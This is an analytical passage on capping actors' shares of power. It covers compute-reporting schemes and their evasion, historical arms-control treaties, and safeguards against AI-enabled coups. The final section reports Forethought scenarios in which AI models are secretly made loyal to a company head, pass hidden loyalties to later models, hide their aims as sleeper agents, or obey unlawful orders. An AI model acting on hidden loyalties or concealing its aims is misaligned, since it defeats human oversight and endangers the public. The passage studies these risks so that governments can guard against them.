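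In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a procedure mainly for verifying a cap on the share of a company's compute that goes into making AI more capable. The company would log every job on the chips it uses, with the type of chip, the time and the number of GPU-hours. For a research job, the log would also include the code and data, the person responsible, any AI agent that launched the job, and any further jobs that the job started. For a customer's request, it would include the account, the model, the amount of text, whether the exchange will be used for training, and the transcript, unless the customer's terms forbid keeping it.

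The company would next convert all GPU-hours into one unit and estimate how much compute sat idle. AI classifiers and human staff would sort the jobs by whether they help make AI more capable. In Dean and Larsen's example, 64 per cent of the compute goes to research that does, and 19 per cent to serving customers.

The company would publish the result, perhaps every two weeks, along with its conversion ratios, its estimated error and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe about 30 of the projects it had classed as not improving capabilities, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used, so that outsiders could judge the labels. Dean and Larsen want misreporting to carry legal liability, for example by making the report part of a company's financial disclosures.

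They expect companies to attack the system, and they list seven ways of doing so. Two of the attacks that worry them most, moving work to compute outside the company and classifying research that improves capabilities as something else, don't require an outright lie. They think the basic procedure is too weak to verify a slowdown, but that extra measures could keep the error to about 6 per cent even under heavy pressure to cheat. Nobody has yet run the system at a frontier developer. Larsen and Dean (2026) wrote, when announcing the plan on their organisation's blog, that they were "not very confident in any given detail".

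A share limit would need only the total, which is the simplest part of this system. A mislabelled job still counts towards the total, so the second attack would not help a company evade the limit, but the first would work well. The error would also have little effect on the measured share. A company that hid 6 per cent of its compute could hold at most 34.7 per cent of the world's total and still appear to hold a third. That difference of about 1.4 percentage points is much smaller than the 33 points by which the choice of definition moved the share in the earlier example.

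Auditors could also check some claims without relying on the company's logs. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used a coil around the supply cable to measure the current flowing into a GPU. He fitted a statistical model to the current during permitted work (idling and answering requests), then looked for current that didn't fit the model. The monitor detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

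If every chip produced false alarms at that rate, a site with 100,000 chips would have more than 11,000 an hour, so auditors would need to combine many readings before acting. The monitor can also fail undetected if the operator secretly runs training while the auditor is recording what permitted work looks like. Auditors also can't use a coil to monitor chips in a building they don't know exists.

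### What the count leaves out

A limit on one thing gives the actors it binds a reason to build up whatever it leaves out, as navies did when treaties capped only certain classes of ship. Existing rules that count the computation used to train a model already have such gaps. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines several, including fine-tuning an existing model, enlarging one, and using more computation for each answer. Another is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model gains much of the large one's ability, but its training run may stay well below the threshold.

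*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier) traces such loopholes to technical ambiguities in how companies must count cost and compute, and proposes seven principles for accounting standards. A developer might also evade the count by splitting one large job into many small ones, but *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist) concludes that cloud companies could probably detect this.

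An actor could stay under a share limit on chips by renting instead of buying, placing chips with a friendly company, or using types of chip that the count omits. Epoch AI's count leaves out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves. The volumes are small today, but a limit would give both companies a reason to make more.

Better algorithms are harder to account for, because they let an actor do more with the same chips. Suppose an actor holds a share *s* of the world's chips and gets *a* times as much out of each as everyone else does. Its effective share is *as*/(*as* + 1 − *s*). With a fifth of the chips and methods four times as efficient, it has half of the world's effective compute, but an accurate chip count would still put its share at 20 per cent.

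An advantage of that size is conceivable. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by between 9 and 900 times a year, depending on the level. If better methods explained all of that, a developer three months ahead would be between 1.7 and 5.5 times as efficient as other developers. With a fifth of the chips, it would have between 30 and 58 per cent of effective compute. Cheaper chips and lower profit margins explain some of the fall, so the true figures are lower. But inspectors can't see an efficient method from outside, and a developer has strong reasons to keep one secret.

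Progress that reaches everyone at once leaves each actor's share unchanged, but it weakens an absolute limit because a fixed number of chips can do more each year. If developers had to publish their training research, as Kokotajlo proposes, an actor with a fifth of the chips would have close to a fifth of the effective compute, so chip counts would measure relative power better.

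## Treaties that capped navies and armies

Between 1919 and 1990, governments set an absolute limit on the German army, a ratio limit for five navies, and a share limit on heavy weapons in Europe. None of these limits is in operation today. The British strategist Colin Gray argued in 1992 that arms control must fail, because states that might fight each other can't agree on limits that matter, and states that can agree hardly need them. A common version of the claim is that a limit lasts only while it matches what its members would do anyway. If that is true, a limit on chips or automated armies would fail as soon as a strong actor badly wanted more.

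### Germany's 100,000 men

After the First World War, the victors limited Germany's armed forces in the Treaty of Versailles. *Chapter I.—Effectives and cadres of the German Army (Art. 159 to 163)*, in the annotated edition from the US State Department's Office of the Historian, limited Germany to 100,000 soldiers from 31 March 1920, including at most 4,000 officers. Germany could use them only to keep order and guard its borders, and had to dissolve the General Staff, which had planned its wars. Other articles banned tanks, submarines and military aircraft, and replaced conscription with volunteers who enlisted for 12 years, so that Germany couldn't build up a reserve by training young men briefly and sending them home.

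Germany had an army of about 800,000 men in the last months of peace in 1914. It missed the March 1920 deadline for cutting that army to 100,000, but a German law fixed the army at that size from January 1921, and the regular army stayed near it until Hitler came to power in 1933.

Germany moved some of its military effort to where the army limit didn't apply. The Treaty of Versailles let the police grow only as fast as the population, but within six months of the treaty taking effect, the Allies allowed Germany to raise its order police to 150,000, one and a half times the size of the army. When they fixed the number of police at 140,000 in 1926, they also stopped counting 15,000 forest guards and night watchmen as police. According to German History in Documents and Images' *The Versailles Treaty*, the army hid weapons from the outset and gave arms, money and training to an illegal paramilitary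 force, the "black Reichswehr". It tested tanks and trained pilots at secret bases in the Soviet Union. It also trained soldiers for the rank above their own, so that 100,000 men could one day lead a much larger army.

The inspectors the Allies sent to Germany had wider powers than most arms inspectors since. The Office of the Historian's *Section IV.—Inter-Allied Commissions of Control (Art. 203 to 210)* records that they could go anywhere in the country as often as they liked, at Germany's expense. Time's *Momentous Transition* describes about 200 Allied officers touring garrisons, forts, ships and dye factories for seven years. The people who held the weapons would not cooperate, and the last commission left in January 1927. Four years later, the Allied ambassadors who supervised the treaty were still dissatisfied with the results. But the stocks the army hid could not have equipped it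 for a major war, and Germany had to build most of its tanks and aircraft after 1933.

The Allies never agreed on the purpose of limiting Germany's military. Fred Tanner points out in *From Versailles to Baghdad*, a study of how victors control the arms of defeated states, that disarming Germany had not been an Allied war aim. Britain's prime minister, Lloyd George, was campaigning to abolish conscription and wanted to bring the troops home. France thought disarmament alone could not keep it safe. For a long time the peace conference left open whether the limit should be temporary or permanent, and whether to negotiate it with Germany. Tanner concludes that limits of this kind can't turn into lasting agreements, because the winners impose them by force and only on the loser.

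The German delegation had offered to accept the abolition of conscription if the other states did the same within two years. The Allies refused, but they replied that their demands were also the "first steps" towards a general reduction of armaments. No general reduction followed, and every later German government could say that the victors had not kept their side of the bargain.

On 16 March 1935 Germany brought back conscription and announced an army of 36 divisions. The Council of the League of Nations condemned the breach a month later, with only Denmark abstaining. Germany rejected the resolution, and no country sent troops.

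Britain instead negotiated a new limit with Germany. In notes exchanged on 18 June 1935, printed in NavWeaps' *Note from the UK Secretary of State for Foreign Affairs*, the two governments agreed that the German fleet would never exceed 35 per cent of the total tonnage of the British Commonwealth's navies. Every 100,000 tons that Britain added would therefore allow Germany another 35,000. Germany could also have submarines again, up to 45 per cent of the British submarine fleet for the present, according to a newspaper report of the time in Papers Past, the New Zealand newspaper archive.

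For years Germany could not have built enough ships to exceed the 35 per cent limit. *Anglo-German Naval Agreement*, an encyclopaedia article on Knowledge (XXG), quotes a British assessment that Germany was unlikely to go much above the figure in the next few years anyway. Germany was short of raw materials and foreign currency, and it gave priority to its army and air force. In January 1939 Hitler approved the Z Plan, a shipbuilding programme that would have exceeded the limit, and in April he ended the agreement.

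Germany's official reason for ending the agreement was different. Britain had just promised to defend Poland, and the *Memorandum from the German Government denouncing the Anglo-German Naval Agreement* argues that this "encirclement policy" had removed the basis of the deal. The *Memorandum from His Majesty's Government Replying to the German Memorandum* quotes Germany's promise to keep to the ratio "in all circumstances". The agreement lasted less than four years and ended about when it would have begun to restrict Germany.

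The Treaty of Versailles is harder to reconcile with the sceptics' claim. No German government would have chosen an army of 100,000, yet Germany kept to roughly that number for more than a decade. French and other Allied troops occupied the Rhineland until 1930, and Germany was too weak to defy them. The limit held without Germany's consent, but only as long as the victors were willing to use force.

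### Five navies at 5:5:3

Every country bound by the Washington Naval Treaty consented to it. In 1921 the United States, Britain and Japan were all building or planning battleships larger than any afloat, and all three governments wanted to save money. In February 1922 they agreed with France and Italy to limit their capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers, which were faster and more lightly armoured. The allowances come from the official text in FCDO (1924).

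| Country | Capital ships allowed (tons) | Ratio | Share of the five countries' total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 | 31% |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 5 | 31% |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 | 18% |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 | 10% |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 | 10% |

No navy was allowed as much as a third of the total, so limiting each navy to a one-third share would have permitted the same fleets. But Britain and the United States together were allowed 61 per cent, which again shows that a cap on each actor does little to limit the combined power of two actors on good terms.

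The five countries gave up more than 1.6 million tons of capital ships, old and new, according to Admiralty Trilogy's *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922* (2025). That is nearly as much as the 1.7 million tons they could keep. They abandoned their building programmes and, with a few exceptions, started no new capital ships for ten years. After that, they could replace a ship once it was 20 years old, but the new ship could not exceed 35,000 tons.

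The exceptions came from a dispute over particular ships. The Americans wanted Japan to scrap the *Mutsu*, a powerful battleship it had just finished. According to Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history site, the compromise was that Japan kept the *Mutsu* and scrapped more of its older ships, the United States completed two battleships that were over 90 per cent finished, and Britain, which had none under construction, could build two.

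Japan's reasons for accepting the smaller number are the most useful lesson here for anyone who wants to cap a rising power. When the talks began, Japan had 55 per cent as many capital ships as the United States but only 18 per cent of the American national income, according to the encyclopaedia article *Washington Naval Treaty*. A ratio of 60 per cent was far more than it could have held in an unlimited race. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* credits Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led the delegation, with seeing this. Limits would take some ships from Japan but more from the United States, leaving the American fleet less of a threat in the Pacific.

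His chief naval adviser, Katō Kanji, drew the opposite conclusion from American industry's ability to turn out warships indefinitely. He thought war was inevitable and Japan had to be as ready for it as possible. Japanese planners believed that a fleet crossing the ocean to attack needed to be at least 50 per cent stronger than the defender. On that theory, Japan could hope to win with 70 per cent of the American tonnage, which meant odds of 1.43 to 1, but would lose with 60 per cent, which meant odds of 1.67 to 1. The difference therefore seemed to decide whether Japan could defend itself, and the navy never stopped wanting the higher ratio. American codebreakers had read the telegrams in which Tokyo told its delegates they could settle for 60 per cent, so the American side had no reason to give way.

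In return, Japan got a promise from Britain and the United States not to build new fortified bases in much of the western Pacific, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong. A fleet fights worse the further it is from docks and fuel, so the promise helped Japan as much as many more ships would have.

### What the navies built instead

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, in the copy held by the National Library of New Zealand, defines a capital ship as a warship of more than 10,000 tons or one with guns larger than eight inches. The treaty did not limit the number of smaller ships. All five navies were soon building cruisers up to these limits, at almost exactly 10,000 tons with eight-inch guns, a type that had hardly existed before 1922.

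Aircraft carriers had their own tonnage limit, but it didn't cover carriers below 10,000 tons, so Japan designed the *Ryūjō* to weigh less than that. The treaty also let the United States and Japan convert unfinished battleships and battlecruisers into large carriers, which became the American *Lexington* and *Saratoga* and the Japanese *Akagi* and *Kaga*. Twenty years later, carriers decided the war in the Pacific, and the battleships that the diplomats had focused on limiting mattered much less.

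A conference at Geneva in 1927 tried to cap cruisers and failed, mainly because Britain wanted many small ones to guard its trade and the United States wanted fewer large ones. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 capped cruisers for the three largest navies. They also agreed to start no capital ships until the end of 1936 and to dispose of several they already had, according to the text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*. Japan's allowance was 60 per cent of the American one in heavy cruisers, about 70 per cent in light cruisers and destroyers, and 100 per cent in submarines.

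Most warships under 600 tons remained exempt, so Japanese designers tried to fit a destroyer's weapons into a hull of that size. One such ship, the *Tomozuru*, capsized in a storm in March 1934, killing about a hundred of its crew. Each new clause closed one gap and made the next one more valuable, but the gaps got smaller, since a 600-ton boat is a poor substitute for a battleship.

### Why Japan left

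Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, which expired for all its signatories at the end of 1936. Japanese naval officers had come to see the ratio as a humiliation as well as a danger. In 1930 a nationalist had shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, a few weeks after he got the London treaty ratified. The cooperation that had made the Washington treaty possible had already ended, since Japan had seized Manchuria in 1931 and announced in 1933 that it would leave the League of Nations.

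Congress had been unwilling to pay for all the ships the treaties allowed, so Japan's navy was stronger relative to the American navy than the three-to-five ratio implied. In March 1934 Congress authorised building up to the full allowance. From then on, staying in the treaty meant that Japan would have to accept the ratio as written.

Japan proposed replacing the ratio with the same upper limit for every navy. Britain and the United States refused. Britain had an empire to protect in several oceans and the United States had two coasts, so equal fleets would have made Japan stronger in its own waters than either of them. Proposals to cap AI chips would meet the same disagreement, because equal holdings do not give equal security to countries with different things to defend.

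In 1936 the remaining powers, Britain, France and the United States, signed another treaty in London, also printed by the National Library of New Zealand. It dropped the limits on fleet totals and restricted only the size of each ship and its guns. Capital ships could displace up to 35,000 tons and carry guns of up to 14 inches. In November 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, with a displacement of about 64,000 tons and 18-inch guns.

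Katō Tomosaburō turned out to be right about the treaty's value to Japan. In July 1940 the US Congress authorised another 1.3 million tons of warships, far more than Japanese shipyards could match.

### A third of Europe's heavy weapons

The CFE Treaty set equal ceilings on the forces of NATO and the Warsaw Pact (listed in Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, 2023). The Soviet Union owned most of the Pact's weapons and could have filled almost all of the Pact's allowance alone, so the treaty also set a lower ceiling for any single country, which the negotiators called the sufficiency rule.

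| Weapon | Each alliance | Any one country | One country's share of both alliances' total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 | 13,300 | 33% |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 20,000 | 33% |
| Artillery | 20,000 | 13,700 | 34% |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 5,150 | 38% |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,500 | 38% |

The "third" was approximate. The Soviet Union cared a great deal about its air defences, and the share for aircraft was higher.

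The Soviet Union declared about 20,700 tanks in the treaty area when it signed, so it had to remove more than 7,000 of them. Two years earlier it had about twice as many there. It had withdrawn some as part of the unilateral cuts Mikhail Gorbachev announced in December 1988, and had moved thousands more by rail to depots east of the Urals, where the treaty didn't apply. NATO governments complained, and Moscow promised in 1991 to destroy part of what it had moved.

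Soviet commanders also transferred three army divisions to coastal defence under the navy and argued, against the treaty's wording, that their tanks no longer counted. *Article III*, a legal analysis of the treaty published by the Federation of American Scientists, explains that the counting rule covers all weapons of the five types in the area, whichever organisation holds them, unless they meet a listed exception. Police and other internal security forces could keep up to 1,000 armoured infantry fighting vehicles, and any above that number counted against the country's limit. This closed the loophole that Germany had used its police to exploit in the 1920s.

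The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Fact Sheet* (2022) describes how inspectors visited declared sites, could demand to see others, and watched weapons being destroyed. A standing committee of the members settled disputes over what the treaty meant. By the end of 1995 the members had destroyed or converted more than 50,000 weapons, more than any other treaty has removed.

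The cuts were very uneven. *CFE Treaty*, a short reference article, says that the treaty had little effect on NATO's forces and that such an outcome would have been inconceivable if the Cold War had not been nearly over. This fits the sceptics' claim. Gorbachev could no longer afford the army he had inherited, and he had announced cuts and started making them before anyone signed. But he could have stopped, and his successors or his generals might have wanted to. Under the treaty, the tanks were scrapped, so no later leader could bring them back.

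### When the alliances changed

The actors that the treaty named soon dissolved, the Warsaw Pact in July 1991 and the Soviet Union that December. The successor states divided the Soviet allowance among themselves, and Russia received 6,400 tanks, 16 per cent of the treaty's total. By the time the treaty came fully into force in 1992, no country was close to a third, so the sufficiency rule remained in the text but restricted no one.

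Other clauses did restrict Russia, especially a regional ceiling on its forces on the northern and southern flanks. Russia exceeded this ceiling while fighting in Chechnya. The other members responded with the Flank Agreement of 1996, which took several Russian districts out of the zone the ceiling covered. The members thus changed the limit to fit the forces, as a sceptic would predict.

Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO in 1999, but their tanks still counted as part of the eastern group under the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. By 2004, after more countries had joined, NATO's members were together entitled to well over half of the weapons the treaty allowed. None of them had broken a limit, because caps on individual countries do not change when a country switches alliances.

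In 1999 the members signed an adapted version, published by the OSCE, the European security organisation. It replaced the limits on the two groups with national ceilings and let other European states join. NATO's members refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its troops from Georgia and Moldova, as it had promised to do when the adapted version was signed. Russia ratified it, but in December 2007 suspended its part in the original treaty, complaining that NATO had grown, that the Baltic states were under no limit, and that the flank rules restricted where it could station forces on its own territory. Russia withdrew from the treaty in November 2023, and NATO's members suspended it in response.

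By then Russia had been at war in Ukraine for almost two years. Before the full invasion it had about 3,000 tanks in active service, less than a quarter of the 13,300 that the sufficiency rule allowed it in Europe alone. The rule dated from a time when NATO feared a surprise attack on all of western Europe. A limit that makes such an attack impossible can still leave a country more than enough tanks to attack a neighbour. Azerbaijan needed even fewer. For years it reported more tanks than its limit of 220, and in 2020 it took back much of the territory it had lost to Armenian forces.

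### Whether the limits changed anything

The phrase "what they would do anyway" is ambiguous because a government's plans depend on what it expects its rivals to do. In 1921 the British Treasury did not want new battleships, but it would have paid for them if the Americans and Japanese had kept building.

Suppose two states each choose whether to build. Each scores the outcome 1 if both build, 3 if both hold back, and 0 if it holds back while the other builds. The effect of a treaty then depends on the score for building alone. If that score is 2, each state prefers to hold back as long as it trusts the other to do the same. A treaty with inspections helps in this case, because without it each might build out of fear. If the score is 4, each state would cheat if it could, and the treaty survives only if the other would find out in time and respond. If one state comes to prefer an open race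 to mutual restraint, inspections will not keep it in the treaty.

In the 1920s, each naval power was probably willing to limit its fleet, at least in battleships, if it trusted the others to do the same. By 1934 Japan's leaders preferred an arms race. Hitler preferred one from the start, and only a shortage of steel held him back. On this reading, the sceptics are right that a limit doesn't survive once a strong member wants to race. But until then, a limit can still help prevent a race that no member wants, which fear alone could have started.

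Powerful states without an ideology like that of Germany or Japan in the 1930s also leave treaties they no longer want. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, when it judged that they no longer served its security.

A limit can also keep slowing a country's rearmament for some time after it ends. The *Yamato* joined the Japanese fleet in December 1941, seven years after Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty, and by then the Americans had begun ten battleships of their own. Large warships took years to build and nobody could hide the slipways, so a country could exceed the old limits only slowly and in public. Germany could raise an army much faster because it had kept its officers and needed only recruits and weapons.

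The evidence is thin because it comes from a handful of treaties, most of them among the same few countries, and each ended amid a larger political break that would have destroyed almost any agreement. The treaties show fairly clearly how governments handle borderline cases in a treaty's definitions, but they are much weaker evidence of how long a limit might last between states whose relations stay tolerable.

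### Chips compared with ships and tanks

AI chips resemble battleships in some ways that would help an inspector. They are expensive, only a few companies can make the best ones, and the largest data centres are as hard to hide as shipyards. Designers also have the same incentive to build right up to a limit. When the United States restricted exports of the fastest chips to China in 2022, Nvidia designed the A800 to fall just within the permitted performance, much as naval architects had designed cruisers to the treaty limit of 10,000 tons.

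Warships stay useful far longer than AI chips. A battleship was useful for 20 years, so a ten-year stop in building left the five navies in roughly the same order as before. The world's stock of AI chips has recently grown about 2.6 times a year. If an owner with 30 per cent of that stock stopped buying while everyone else's holdings kept growing at that rate, its share would fall to 14 per cent after one year and 6 per cent after two. No government would accept even a short stop unless all its rivals stopped too. A state that broke such an agreement could be far ahead within a year or two, much less time than a navy would have needed to cheat by building a battleship.

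Battleships are useful only to navies, and taxpayers saved money when the five powers scrapped theirs. But the same chip can be used for medical research and for planning air strikes, so scrapping a third of a country's chips would take away services that its companies sell and its citizens use every day. In this respect chips are more like the dye factories that Allied officers had to inspect in the 1920s because the same plants could make explosives and poison gas. The inspectors could check what a factory produced, but a treaty cap on how much dye Germany made would not have made sense.

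Another difference is that governments that signed naval treaties already owned the ships, while companies own most AI chips. A government that accepted a limit on its country's total would have to decide which companies must give up chips, and then make those companies comply.

### Nuclear limits after New START

Nuclear warheads are a better comparison for chips than tanks are, because a state can hold warheads in reserve and put them into service quickly. The number it has deployed on a given day may therefore be a poor guide to how many it could deploy within a year.

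New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, dealt with only part of this problem. Under the rules described in the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, each side could deploy up to 1,550 warheads on up to 700 long-range missiles and bombers. Each could have up to 800 launchers and bombers in all, including those not in use, a limit meant to make breakout harder. The treaty did not limit warheads in storage. It counted the actual number of warheads on each missile, but counted each bomber as one warhead even if it could carry 16 to 20, because neither side normally keeps the weapons on board and inspectors would have found nothing to count. A country could therefore have stayed within the 1,550 limit and still been able to use many more warheads.

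New START let the United States and Russia each make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. In ten of them, at missile, submarine and air bases, inspectors could choose a deployed missile and count the covered objects on its nose. The other eight were for sites that held only non-deployed missiles, launchers and bombers. The inspections mattered because satellite images show silos and submarines but not how many warheads are inside a missile. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023.

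New START expired on 5 February 2026. Vladimir Putin had offered the previous September to keep to its main limits for another year. Xiaodon Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that the United States never formally answered. A few days after the expiry, the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that Russia would stay within the limits for as long as the United States did. Jyri Lavikainen (2026) advises treating the offer with suspicion in *Expiration of New START*.

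American officials gave two main reasons for wanting a different treaty, both about weapons that New START did not count. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, called Russia's lead in shorter-range nuclear weapons an "intolerable disadvantage". He also pointed to the growth of China's arsenal, which no treaty has ever limited. Japan's complaints in the 1930s, by contrast, were about countries that took part in the same negotiations. China answers that it has far fewer warheads than the United States or Russia and that they should cut first. To bring China in, a new treaty would have to either give it a lower limit, as the Washington Naval Treaty did to Japan, or let it build up to equality.

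It is unclear how far either side has moved since. Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) reported within a week of the expiry that the US Navy had begun putting more missiles on some submarines. TWZ's *What the Sunset of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean* reported that the navy had sealed four of the 24 launch tubes on each of these submarines to comply with the treaty, and that it was unclear how much work reopening them would take. In July the Russian ambassador in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, said that the United States had not officially announced any increase in warheads but had confirmed that it was ready to use its reserve, according to *Гатилов* (2026) in the Russian government's newspaper, Российская газета. The Federation of American Scientists expects in *The Aftermath* that the United States could load some reserve warheads rapidly, while other steps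 would take longer.

The two countries may still have forces of roughly the size the treaty left them with, because neither has yet chosen to expand them. But neither can now check the other's missiles, so each has to plan for the possibility that the other has started expanding.

Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussed nuclear weapons for part of an 80-minute meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their declaration gave no timetable and did not mention a treaty to reduce arsenals, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), proposes that the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France first freeze their nuclear forces at their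 present size. As of December, no negotiations on limits had begun.

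## Limits on command of automated forces inside one country

Arms treaties treat each state as a single actor, so a country could obey all of them while one president or general took sole control of its army and used it against parliament and the courts. A limit that prevents this has to cap the share of a country's armed force that any one person or faction may command.

A coup is an illegal seizure of power by people inside the state, usually with soldiers' support. Forethought reports more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers there stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. In an April 2025 report for Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this protection by doing the work of soldiers who might refuse to take part.

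### How a few people could take over a state

In one scenario, tension with a rival state pushes an army to replace soldiers with robots quickly. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and his orders, but never settle which takes priority. In some situations, the robots will therefore carry out an illegal order that human soldiers would have refused. The military AI of 2025 followed instructions without judging whether they were legal, and human operators were responsible for keeping within the law.

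AI could also be secretly loyal to someone outside the chain of command. Forethought thinks the person most likely to arrange this is the head of an AI company who has replaced the staff with AI systems. This person could tell those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal, and each generation could pass the loyalty on, eventually to robots that an army buys. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that hide their aims until they can act on them. In 2025 such deception was crude and easy to find, but future auditors may know much less about the newest models than the company that built them does.

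If only one group had the best AI, it might not need the army's robots to be loyal to it. It could hack them, disabling some and commanding the rest, or design its own weapons and build them in automated factories. In another scenario, a government tries to break up a company that owns a large robot workforce, and the chief executive orders the robots to make an army of tiny drones.

A cap on how many robots one person may command would restrain the head of state. But it would not reveal whether robots that appear to be under other people's command are secretly loyal to someone else, and it would not cover drones that have not been built yet. Forethought therefore wants governments to monitor any factory that could quickly switch to making weapons, whatever it makes now.

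### Why small forces have been enough

In the 1960s, 150 soldiers overthrew President Léon M'Ba of Gabon, though French troops restored him to office within days. In 1967, 60 troops removed President Christophe Soglo of Dahomey, now Benin, and in 1981, 10 soldiers carried out a coup in Ghana. The other soldiers in each country stayed out of it, so the plotters did not have to defeat them. Forethought lists reasons why soldiers might do this: fear of bloodshed, a belief that the plotters have popular support, confusion about what is going on until it is too late, or inertia.

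The earlier threshold for states applies here too. If all units are equally effective and t is the fraction of the remaining forces that fight the plotters, the plotters need more than t/(1 + t) of all forces. If 5 per cent of the remaining forces resist, the plotters need slightly less than 5 per cent of the total, and if nobody resists, any armed group is large enough.

Limiting each commander to 10 per cent of a country's forces does not by itself protect against a rebellion. If the country divides its forces into ten equal commands, any two can overpower a third that rebels, but the rebel wins if none of the other nine intervenes.

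Automation could raise or lower t. Robots that reliably refused unlawful orders and defended the constitution could raise it, because they would not hesitate out of fear or confusion. But a plotter who could switch off the other nine commands would need only one. Forethought recommends a remote off-switch for autonomous weapons, hard-coded so that it doesn't depend on the AI's own judgement. This could stop a rebel command, but one person who held the switches for every command could also use them to prevent resistance, so control of the switches would need to be divided as carefully as control of the weapons.

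### Dividing commanders and suppliers

Forethought's rule is that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. An army could keep its present chain of command and put each lower-ranking officer in charge of a small group of robots, so that a general could command a large force only through human subordinates. Or it could let large groups of robots act together but require several officials to approve their orders. Larger changes to the robots' objectives would need more approvals, and a court could veto unlawful orders. Forethought more tentatively suggests barring AI weapons from firing on citizens at home, which would leave human soldiers to deal with any insurrection.

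The rule for suppliers is that military AI should come from several independent providers. Dividing forces among many commanders is not enough. Suppose a country has ten commands that each hold 10 per cent of its forces, and one supplier's model runs the robots in seven of them. A dishonest executive who had planted a hidden loyalty in that model, or a hacker who had found a flaw in it, could reach 70 per cent of the country's forces. An inspector who checked only each commander's share would miss this risk.

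Suppose the government then spreads the contracts so that five suppliers run two commands each, which cuts the largest supplier's share to 20 per cent. But if four of the five used the same developer's AI to write their control software, that developer could have planted the same flaw in all four, and the share at risk would be 80 per cent. Forethought thinks this could easily happen, because contractors may have to use the best AI available to stay competitive. It therefore wants AI from different developers to be used in designing the weapons as well as in piloting them.

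A limit on the share of an automated force that any one developer may supply cannot be lower than 1/n, where n is the number of capable developers. As of April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a hard test of scientific knowledge. An army that bought only from those three would have to get at least a third of its force from one of them.

Someone also has to decide which orders are unlawful. One option is to train the machines to defer to a committee, such as a court, but the committee could then stage the coup. Soldiers today would probably ignore a supreme court that declared itself the government, but machines that always deferred to the court would obey it. Forethought has no general solution and recommends testing the machines on very many odd cases before deployment.

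A leader who wants to seize power could try to repeal all these rules. The authors reply that many such people are opportunists who act only when they have an easy chance, and that repealing a rule takes time and alerts others who would lose from the repeal.

### Evidence from divided armies

Rulers who feared their generals have often divided their armed forces, a practice political scientists call counterbalancing. Erica De Bruin explains in an interview, Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, that the ruler sets up a presidential guard, militarised police or a militia outside the army's chain of command. These forces have access to the places plotters would need to seize, so they can try to stop a coup.

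To test whether counterbalancing works, De Bruin (2021) collected data on how 375 security forces in 110 countries were commanded, staffed, equipped and deployed between 1960 and 2010. The data come from more than 2,200 documents, memoirs and news stories (De Bruin, *6+1 Questions*, 2021). Many earlier studies had looked mainly at rulers who counterbalanced and stayed in power, which made it hard to tell whether counterbalancing was the reason they survived.

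Nearly half of all coup attempts succeed. De Bruin (2018) found in *Preventing Coups d'état* that attempts are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance their military with separate forces. One plausible explanation is that officers from separate forces rarely meet, so they find it hard to plan together. Another is that members of a presidential guard fight because they expect the new rulers to demote or disband them. De Bruin examined sixteen coup attempts, twelve of which failed, and found that the guards' reasons to resist mattered more than the difficulty of planning together.

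This finding makes the method harder to apply to robots, which have no careers to lose. Resistance to a coup would have to come from the human officers who command them, or from training the robots to refuse. If a country automated its officers too, it could divide its forces into ten separate commands and still have nobody in them with an interest in stopping a coup.

Counterbalancing also failed to deter attempts. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, a review of De Bruin's 2020 book, a coup attempt was more likely in the year after a ruler created a new force. De Bruin attributes this to the regular army's resentment of its new rival. But rulers may create new forces because they already expect a coup, and De Bruin acknowledges that the data can't rule this out.

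The type of force seemed to matter. Sierra Leone and Cuba set up paramilitary police and their rulers stayed in power, while Ghana's presidential guard and Mali's popular militia did not save theirs. In the full data, new militias and intelligence services raised the risk of a coup attempt. New militarised police and presidential guards did not, so factors other than the type of force may have contributed to the Ghanaian ruler's fall.

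A new guard force may make coups less likely to succeed, but an increase in attempts can cancel that benefit. Suppose a country has a 2 per cent chance of a coup attempt each year and half of attempts succeed, so the yearly chance of a successful coup is 1 per cent. If the guard force doubles the chance of an attempt, it has to cut the success rate to below 25 per cent to make the ruler any safer.

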